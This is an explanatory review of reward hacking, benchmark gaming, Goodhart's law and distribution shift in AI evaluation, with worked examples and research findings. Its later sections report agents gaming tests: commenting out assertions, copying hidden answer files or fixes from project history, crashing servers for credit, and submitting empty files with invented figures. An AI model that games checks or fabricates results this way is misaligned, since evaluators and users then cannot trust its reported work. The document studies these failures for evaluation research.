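# Reward hacking and gamed metrics in evaluating AI systems under distribution shift

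## What does a test score measure, and how can it mislead?

An AI evaluation is a test in which a person or a program scores an AI system's results on a set of tasks and combines the scores into a single number. Developers use such numbers to decide which version of a model to release, and customers use them to choose between products. They mostly want to know how the system will do on real work, such as repairing their software or spotting disease on an X-ray, but the number is easier to check.

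The intended goal is what the people who set a task want, whether or not any score captures it. A proxy is a measurable score that they use in its place. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. Evaluators who doubt a proxy can check it against a gold score, a measurement that takes more work but that they trust more, such as an experienced programmer's reading of the code. Gold scores contain errors too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats a benchmark score as support for an inference about a capability. That inference has several steps, any of which can fail.

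### From a task to a claim about use

SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) that evaluators used widely in 2025. The intended goal is an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other tools) that repairs software as a competent programmer would. Each task gives the agent a real codebase with a bug and a description of the bug, and the agent edits the code to fix it. A grader is whatever turns an output into a score. Here it is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes these tests, and people conclude from it that the agent will be useful on their own code.

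A coding test can mislead when its tasks cover only part of a programmer's job. A high score on repairing bugs that come with clear descriptions and ready-made tests is weak evidence about the rest of the job. A score can also mislead when the model has access to the answers. The bugs come from real projects, so a later version of the code may already contain the fix. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched CAISI's test logs in late 2025 and found agents that had read the newer code on GitHub or installed it with a package manager. This is a form of contamination, in which test items or their answers reach the model through a search during the test or earlier, through its training data.

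The output depends on the model, the prompt, the settings and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. One complete choice of all four is called a configuration. Strictly, a score belongs to a configuration, although headlines usually attach it to the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness whether or not the model then acts differently.

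The CAISI logs also include cases where the grader failed. Some agents commented out the assertions, the lines in a unit test that compare the program's result with the correct one, so the tests passed without checking the result. These runs count towards the pass rate but not the solve rate, which is the share of tasks that the grader accepts without any cheating.

An average doesn't show which tasks a system failed, and it can hide how much of the gap between two systems is due to luck. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The last step is to use the average on the test's bugs to predict how a system will do on a company's own bugs, and this usually rests only on an assumption that the two sets of bugs are alike.

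### Hacking, gaming and shift

A score can be precise and still mislead. Three causes of this deserve separate names, because they call for different remedies.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and the training program strengthens whatever earns reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments with loopholes, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Rogero retells two old examples that fit this distinction. A boat in a racing game circled, collecting powerups, and never finished the race, so its designers needed a better scoring rule. A simulated body slid along the ground by exploiting a simulator bug and never learned to walk, so the simulator needed fixing.

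The word "reward" applies only loosely to tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. METR interprets cheating on evaluations as evidence of a habit the model picked up in training.

People game a benchmark when they raise a published score without a matching gain in the ability it should show. A developer might train a model on material that closely resembles the test, or try fifty prompts and publish the result of the best one. Developers can try many prompts in good faith. But the configuration that scores best on the selection set, the items used to decide which configuration to keep, probably had some luck, so its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. The usual protection is a held-out set, which contains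 items that nobody has used for training or selection.

Hacking and gaming both fall under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers several mechanisms, including overoptimisation, in which optimising the proxy further makes the gold score fall.

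Distribution shift needs no pressure on the score at all. It is a difference between the inputs, outputs or conditions on which someone established a score and those to which they apply it. Take a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays:

- Under covariate shift the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a hospital buys scanners of another make and its images come out looking different.
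- Under label shift the mix of right answers changes while each kind of case looks as it did before, as when the program moves from a ward where a third of the X-rays show pneumonia to a clinic where one in a hundred does.
- Under concept shift the right answer for the same input changes, as when one hospital records pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentions it as a possibility and another records it only on a firmer finding.

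### A classifier that recognised the hospital

All three kinds of difference appear in one well-known study. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained image classifiers on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on the two together, and tested each on patients who were not in its training data. They used no Indiana images to train these classifiers, so the Indiana data served as the outside test.

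They measured performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | NIH and Mount Sinai test images, pooled | Mount Sinai alone | NIH alone | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
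| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the classifier trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled images but far lower on either hospital's images alone. The pooled score is higher because it also includes pairs of X-rays from different hospitals. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. At those rates, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score roughly 0.86. About 73% of pairs compare a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia to an NIH X-ray without it, and the rule ranks these correctly. About 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and count half, as ties. The rule gets the remaining pairs, under 2%, wrong. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they tested this rule.

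A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

A classifier can detect the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia, so the researchers ran an experiment to check. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same rate, the classifier scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Since the cohorts differed by design only in that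 split, the higher score at the original hospitals very probably came from recognising the hospital. The drop in Indiana is less certain than that increase, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Testing on held-out images did not protect against this problem. Every figure above comes from such images, and new ones from the same two hospitals would presumably have confirmed the 0.931. Splitting the score by hospital would have raised suspicion, but only in someone who already thought the hospital might matter. Within Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell their portable X-rays apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the different scanners only after looking through the images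 by hand.

Testing at a different hospital does not expose every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier that has learned to find the tube might do well at many hospitals while missing untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

The jointly trained classifier was still a reasonable choice. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was the highest of the three, though the margins of error were wide. But a buyer who relied on its home score would have expected far too much of it. At a threshold that caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases, 28% of the X-rays it flagged in the pooled test set were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in Indiana, partly because pneumonia was much rarer there.

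### Does the system have to know?

Rogero writes that the pneumonia models "reward hacked", and there is a decent case for the phrase. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines reward hacking formally. Developers optimise a proxy reward, R̂, because the true reward, R, is often unavailable, and hacking occurs when a system maximises R̂ through loopholes but does poorly on R. The classifier seems to fit this definition if R̂ is the pooled score and R is accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital.

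The objection to calling this "hacking" is that nothing searched for a loophole. Training strengthened whatever patterns predicted the labels, and the hospital did predict them. Within those two hospitals, using that pattern is sound statistics, since a doctor who knows that a third of her ward's X-rays show pneumonia should suspect it more readily. "Hacking" also suggests the wrong remedies. Instructions can't fix an image classifier, but equalising the two hospitals' pneumonia rates in the training data removed nearly all of the gap between its scores at those hospitals and in Indiana. The broad name is defensible if it implies nothing about motive, but "shortcut" is less confusing.

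CAISI's definition of cheating on tests does not depend on the model's motive. Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as a model's exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that makes the measurement invalid. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model accesses information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. In one of CAISI's cybersecurity benchmarks, agents were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server. Some instead flooded the server until it crashed, and the grader gave them credit. The score overstated their skill whether or not they understood that a crash was not the goal. According to an accompanying background page from NIST, CAISI's parent institute, validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's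 intent, and what the model understood, or should have understood, is a separate matter.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly forbidden and serves as a shortcut to the goal. AISI adds that the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent.

A stricter definition would reserve the term "reward hacking" for systems that know they are acting against their designers' wishes. METR leans somewhat towards this definition without requiring such knowledge. It asked the AI monitor it used to detect cheating to estimate how likely it was that the agent had cheated on purpose, and it left one task out of its tally partly because it could not tell whether models were breaking a rule strategically or had forgotten it. But the stricter definition would exclude the boat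 race, a standard example of reward hacking, because, as METR notes, the agent had no way of knowing what its designers wanted.

Modern language models can comment on their own behavior. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether one of its hacks matched the user's intention, o3 answered no every time, although it reliably answered yes on some other tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model that hacks once in a run almost always hacks again, so the hacking is probably not accidental.

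Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, set AI agents a problem very like the one in the X-rays. In one of their tasks each row of a table belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent must predict

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x holds the row's features, β their weights, and bₑ an offset peculiar to entity e that the features do nothing to reveal. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can average an entity's known values and score very well. A hidden test set contains only new entities, and there the lookup is worthless. Across this and two related tasks, an AI judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the hacked runs for six of the seven agents. But awareness of a shortcut is a different thing from awareness that nobody wanted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its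 hacked runs.

AISI's results point to the same difficulty. The models it tested described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not reason about it at all in what they wrote before answering. Counting only the cases where a model knew it was cheating would therefore rely on the least dependable evidence an evaluator has. Whether a model knew does matter when deciding how far to trust it with real work, and NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important question in its own right. But an innocent exploit distorts a comparison of scores as much as a deliberate one, because either way the model that kept to the spirit of the task gets the lower score.

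## Why does pushing a score up weaken its link to the goal?

Optimisation can itself create a distribution shift, unlike in the X-ray study, where the hospitals differed before anyone trained a classifier on their images. For example, chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare answers from the current chatbot, train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If this works, the chatbot no longer writes the kind of answers that people compared, so the reward model is scoring text on which nobody has checked its predictions.

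Training steers a model towards answers that score highly, so the new answers it produces are not a random sample of unfamiliar text. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model scores it too highly by mistake, and training favours both kinds. An error that affected one answer in ten thousand would hardly show up in a check on ordinary answers, but training can make such answers common.

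### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms by which optimising a metric breaks its relationship with a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart needs only noise. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high metric also selects for a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect when goal and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected goal rises with the score, but only by the fraction

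Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a score two points above average predicts a result one point above average. High scores therefore overestimate the result, which also causes the winner's curse. But a higher score still predicts a better result, so this kind of noise can't by itself make further optimisation harmful.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. One cause is a proxy that is too simple to match the goal across the full range of outputs. Suppose that answers improve with length up to 400 words and then get worse, and that people compared only answers of 50 to 300 words. A reward model that had learned "longer is better" would agree with most of their choices, but training against it could produce 2,000-word answers. Gao and colleagues report something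 like this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The relationship between the score and the goal may also change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Even careful study of ordinary winds would not reveal the fault, because the instrument measures them accurately. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A statistician can correct for noise by discounting high scores, but a sharp change outside the observed range is much harder to anticipate.

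In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise her pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a prompt revision that raised an AI judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

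Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. In the standard example, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Benchmark gaming by developers also fits this category. The agents in CAISI's logs that commented out a test's assertions arguably fit it too, since they changed something that the test's designers had assumed would stay fixed.

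### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the gold score changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to produce the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to act as proxies.

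They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the system from the starting model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the factor by which an output's probability has changed, averaged over the outputs the optimised system produces. If a system came to produce only the answers that used to make up a tenth of its output, in their old proportions, each would be ten times as likely as before and the KL divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3.

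Best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank the possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's quantile, so that u = 0.99 marks the top 1%. The winner falls below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. An answer at quantile u therefore becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this ratio over the winners is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact when no two answers tie, and an upper bound otherwise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted well:

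best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the damage that eventually overtakes it. They fitted both from data, separately for each method. With the invented values a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, best-of-n gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
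| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/2b = 2 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4. The peak is flat enough that a developer who sampled 1,000 answers when 147 would have been best would lose less than 5% of the gain. The proxy score would still be rising, so it would not reveal the loss.

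Best-of-n moves away from the original model slowly because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence to reach its peak. With the invented coefficients, the peak would be at d ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 400. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it for this.

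The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. They found that larger proxies did less damage and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence, though they tried only two sizes.

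*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve also fitted well for these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so there is better evidence that the gold score rises and then falls than that the curve has a logarithmic term.

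Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed noise can't make the gold score decline. They did not test this interpretation separately. Their gold score also came from a model, so the curves don't show any mistakes it shared with the proxies. They did not think their models were capable of adversarial strategies, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

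### Why some proxies do harm from the start

A proxy need not help at first. Wahi shows this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. A system has five possible outputs, and two proxies score them differently:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
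| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.31. When best-of-n uses proxy A, it rises to 0.68 at n = 8, because selection mostly replaces the worthless output 1 with the excellent output 3. Larger samples start to include outputs 4 and 5, which proxy A overrates. The average falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as best-of-n selects output 5 more often. Under proxy B, the true reward falls immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2 and 0.05 at n = 4.

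The two proxies err on different outputs. Proxy A is nearly right about the 96% of outputs that the system usually produces and badly wrong about the rare ones, while proxy B is wrong about the most common output. Across the starting outputs, proxy A's correlation with the true reward is 0.93 and proxy B's is −0.43. Anyone who checked them on ordinary outputs would approve A and reject B, even though heavy optimisation against A also leaves the true reward below its starting point.

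Limiting the optimiser protects against only one of these errors. Wahi also tried a restricted method, a rough stand-in for changing a prompt, that could shift the output probabilities in only one pattern and by a limited amount. Its true reward finished at 0.60 under proxy A, because it could not concentrate on output 5, but fell to 0.04 under proxy B. Distance from the starting model is therefore a poor guide to danger unless the errors are far from that model.

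### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a demanding standard for proxy rewards. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders by expected total reward. A proxy is unhackable if increasing its expected reward can never lower the true reward.

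They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or not clean it, but becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning just the attic half the time then earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the option that is worse for the owner higher.

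Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and better policies lie further along it. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in frequencies raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Such a change is always available when policies can vary continuously, so two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This remains true when the system is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. If it is restricted to a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy outside these two cases always exists.

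The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. More importantly, it assumes that any pair of policies counts, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns. Both of Wahi's proxies are hackable in this sense, as is almost any proxy a developer could write, so the definition doesn't help developers decide which proxies are worth using.

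*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) weakens the standard by adding a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or the chatbot before RLHF. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Optimising for it led the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

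This definition fits the toy model better. Proxy A is a correlated proxy that optimisation can hack, and proxy B was never a reasonable proxy. But the threshold is lenient. At n = 80, selection with proxy A has lost almost all of its earlier gain, but the definition doesn't count this as hacking because the true reward is 0.32, still slightly above its starting value.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

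true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is another measure of distance from the base policy. It is the average probability ratio minus one, whereas KL is the average logarithm of the ratio, so χ² grows much faster when the new policy does things that were very rare under the base policy. The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything that had zero probability under the base policy. For proxy A, it guarantees a true reward of at least 0.43 at n = 2 and 0.61 at n = 8, where the actual values are 0.48 and 0.68. At n = 100 the guarantee drops to 0.18, below the starting value, so it no longer rules out harm. A developer could in principle stop before that point without seeing the true reward of the optimised system, but would need a reliable estimate of r.

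### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the largest errors matters as well as their location. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if very large errors are rare but much more common than under an exponential or normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines training with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the base model. It shows that relaxing the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility if errors are light-tailed, but that with heavy-tailed errors some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model.

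The KL penalty fails when the probability of large errors falls too slowly with their size. Suppose errors above t occur with probability 1/t². A model that shifts 1% of its outputs to answers with errors above 1,000 raises its average proxy score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Shifting one output in 100,000 to errors above a million raises the score at least as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. As the errors get larger, the penalty for a given rise shrinks towards zero, and nearly all of the model's answers stay the same. If errors above t had probability e⁻ᵗ instead, either shift would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

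*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a metric equal to the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is weak when the error is normally distributed, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, so the catastrophe they describe is a warning about other or future rewards. A pass rate can't produce it in its pure form, because a score between 0 and 1 can't have unlimited errors. But in Wahi's toy model, where every score also lies between 0 and 1, selection still drove the true reward far below its starting value.

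### Checking the top of the score range

Best-of-n mostly picks answers with high proxy scores, which an ordinary check rarely samples. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of proxy scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, therefore plot true quality against the quantile of the proxy score. The expected quality of best-of-n is the average of this curve, weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹ at quantile u. They prove that expected quality can fall as n grows only if the curve turns down somewhere.

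The effect of very strong selection on a proxy score depends on the score's errors. If true quality has a maximum and the errors are independent of it, normal errors let selection approach that maximum. Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, make quality plateau, and heavy-tailed errors eventually return it to that of a random answer. If normal errors are instead largest for the poorest answers, selection can do worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where this kind of selection failed, the proxy still ranked answers correctly 82.8% of the time, so good average accuracy does not prevent this failure.

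Their proposed check compares the average true quality of the top-scoring answers with that of all answers. For Wahi's proxy A, the top 1% of outputs have an average true reward of 0.25, against 0.31 overall, so this check would catch a problem that can't be seen from the correlation of 0.93. Gui and colleagues use half of the labelled data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test whether that limit helps.

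On real data, Gui and colleagues tested several subjects, base models and reward models, and found failures of this kind only in code generation. Their measure was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit on n would help, so it supplements existing checks. In a separate controlled experiment on mathematics problems, one reward model scored the answers without the questions. The share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. There was no clear decline when the same reward model was also given the questions.

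A curve that is still rising may not keep rising with larger samples. In the simulations, some errors were heavy-tailed enough to make the curve fall eventually, but it showed no decline up to n = 512. The check also needs correct labels for the top-scoring answers, which may be the hardest to judge.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the system close to its starting point, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues they had the same effect on the gold score. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

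Laidlaw and colleagues report a seemingly more favourable result from their RLHF experiment. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. Replacing KL with χ² raised it slightly, to 16.94. The findings are compatible because a penalty can be far better than training with no restraint without being better than stopping at the right time. Both penalty figures also come from the strength that worked best, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess.

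The usual KL penalty works less well for agents that take many steps, because it compares the new policy's choices with the base policy's in each situation, and small changes in those choices can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy close to the base policy at every step still left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by penalising changes in the states the agent reached. The true reward was −72,600 for the base policy, −73,400 with the usual KL penalty and −48,900 with a KL penalty on states and actions together.

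Even where KL divergence measures the right thing, limiting it gives only modest protection. Wahi notes that if the proxy's errors lie within a range of width W, optimisation can widen the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most W√(KL/2). For W = 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows an extra gap of 0.1. A KL divergence of 2 allows an extra gap of 1, which is already the most that errors in that range could produce. Staying close to the starting model helps when the proxy is accurate near it and has bounded or light-tailed errors, but it doesn't help with a proxy like B, which is best not optimised at all.

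Early stopping has a practical difficulty too, because the proxy score usually gives no sign that the peak has passed. Developers need gold scores along the way or a budget fixed in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive such a budget from the amount of preference data. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

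where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising the KL budget by only about 2.3. The derivation assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, which real answers surely violate. Still, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments where a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold score.

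Developers can also address the distribution shift directly by collecting new comparisons on the optimised model's own answers and training a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and can hold only up to some number of rounds. New comparisons also don't correct mistakes that the people or models labelling them keep making.

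## How do AI agents cheat on tests, and how often?

A chatbot trained against a reward model can exploit the reward model's mistakes only through the answers it writes. An AI agent can also read files, run programs and, often, search the web, so it may find a weakness in a test during a single run, even if nobody trained it on that test.

### Four families of exploit

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts agents' exploits into six categories, which fit into four broader families: finding the answer, changing the tests or tailoring code to them, exploiting the grader, and fabricating or selecting results. The boundaries between families are loose, and one run can involve several families.

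The simplest way to cheat is to find the answer. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent has to search a large server log for records that meet certain conditions. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's list of matching records in a folder that the instructions didn't mention, and copied it. This took two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to search the log honestly. Agents also find answers on the web and in a software project's history. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in which 18–25% of the passes by Claude Opus models relied on answers from the project history.

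An agent can change the tests by editing the program that checks its work or the settings that program uses. In a task about making code faster, one agent reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without improving the code much. In special-casing, the agent leaves the tests unchanged but writes code that returns the right results for the cases it can see and fails on others.

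An agent exploits a grader by submitting something the grader accepts in place of the work, such as a correctly formatted but almost empty file. Agents can also exploit graders that read prose. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers who did not appear in their instructions, and to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

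Fabrication, meaning faking or skipping required steps, made up 31% of exploits across all models and tasks in Thaman's benchmark. One task asked agents to build a predictive model in five steps and report how well it worked. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never loaded the predictive model, and submitted an empty file along with plausible invented figures.

Selecting results is harder to recognise as cheating. An agent can train the same model several times with different random seeds and report only the best score. It can also fool itself by trusting its best-looking runs. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of agents trying to train a small language model faster. Only 16% of the experiments that the agents read as improvements really beat the best result so far. Repeating an experiment without changes altered the result by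 more than most of the agents' ideas did, so the apparent improvements were often noise.

### What the main benchmarks found

To measure cheating, a researcher has to give agents an opportunity to cheat and then decide what counts as taking it. ImpossibleBench (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, makes that decision easy. Its coding tasks have tests that conflict with the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. But such tasks can't show whether an agent would cheat when it could succeed honestly. Phan and colleagues also object that an agent may assume an obviously inconsistent test is a mistake and openly fix it, which is reasonable.

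Every task in Thaman's study can be solved without cheating. He ran 13 models on data-processing and programming tasks, searched the logs for exploits using fixed rules, and scored correctness separately. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. He checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found that three had been flagged wrongly.

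The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals are far apart (0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause because it strengthens any shortcut that earns reward. But the models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

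Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found much more cheating. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles in which an agent exploits a flaw to find a hidden string called a flag. The puzzles come from past competitions and have published solutions, and the agents could search the web. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program audited all 1,518 runs, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. The analysis leaves out 23 runs by a model that mostly gave up at once.

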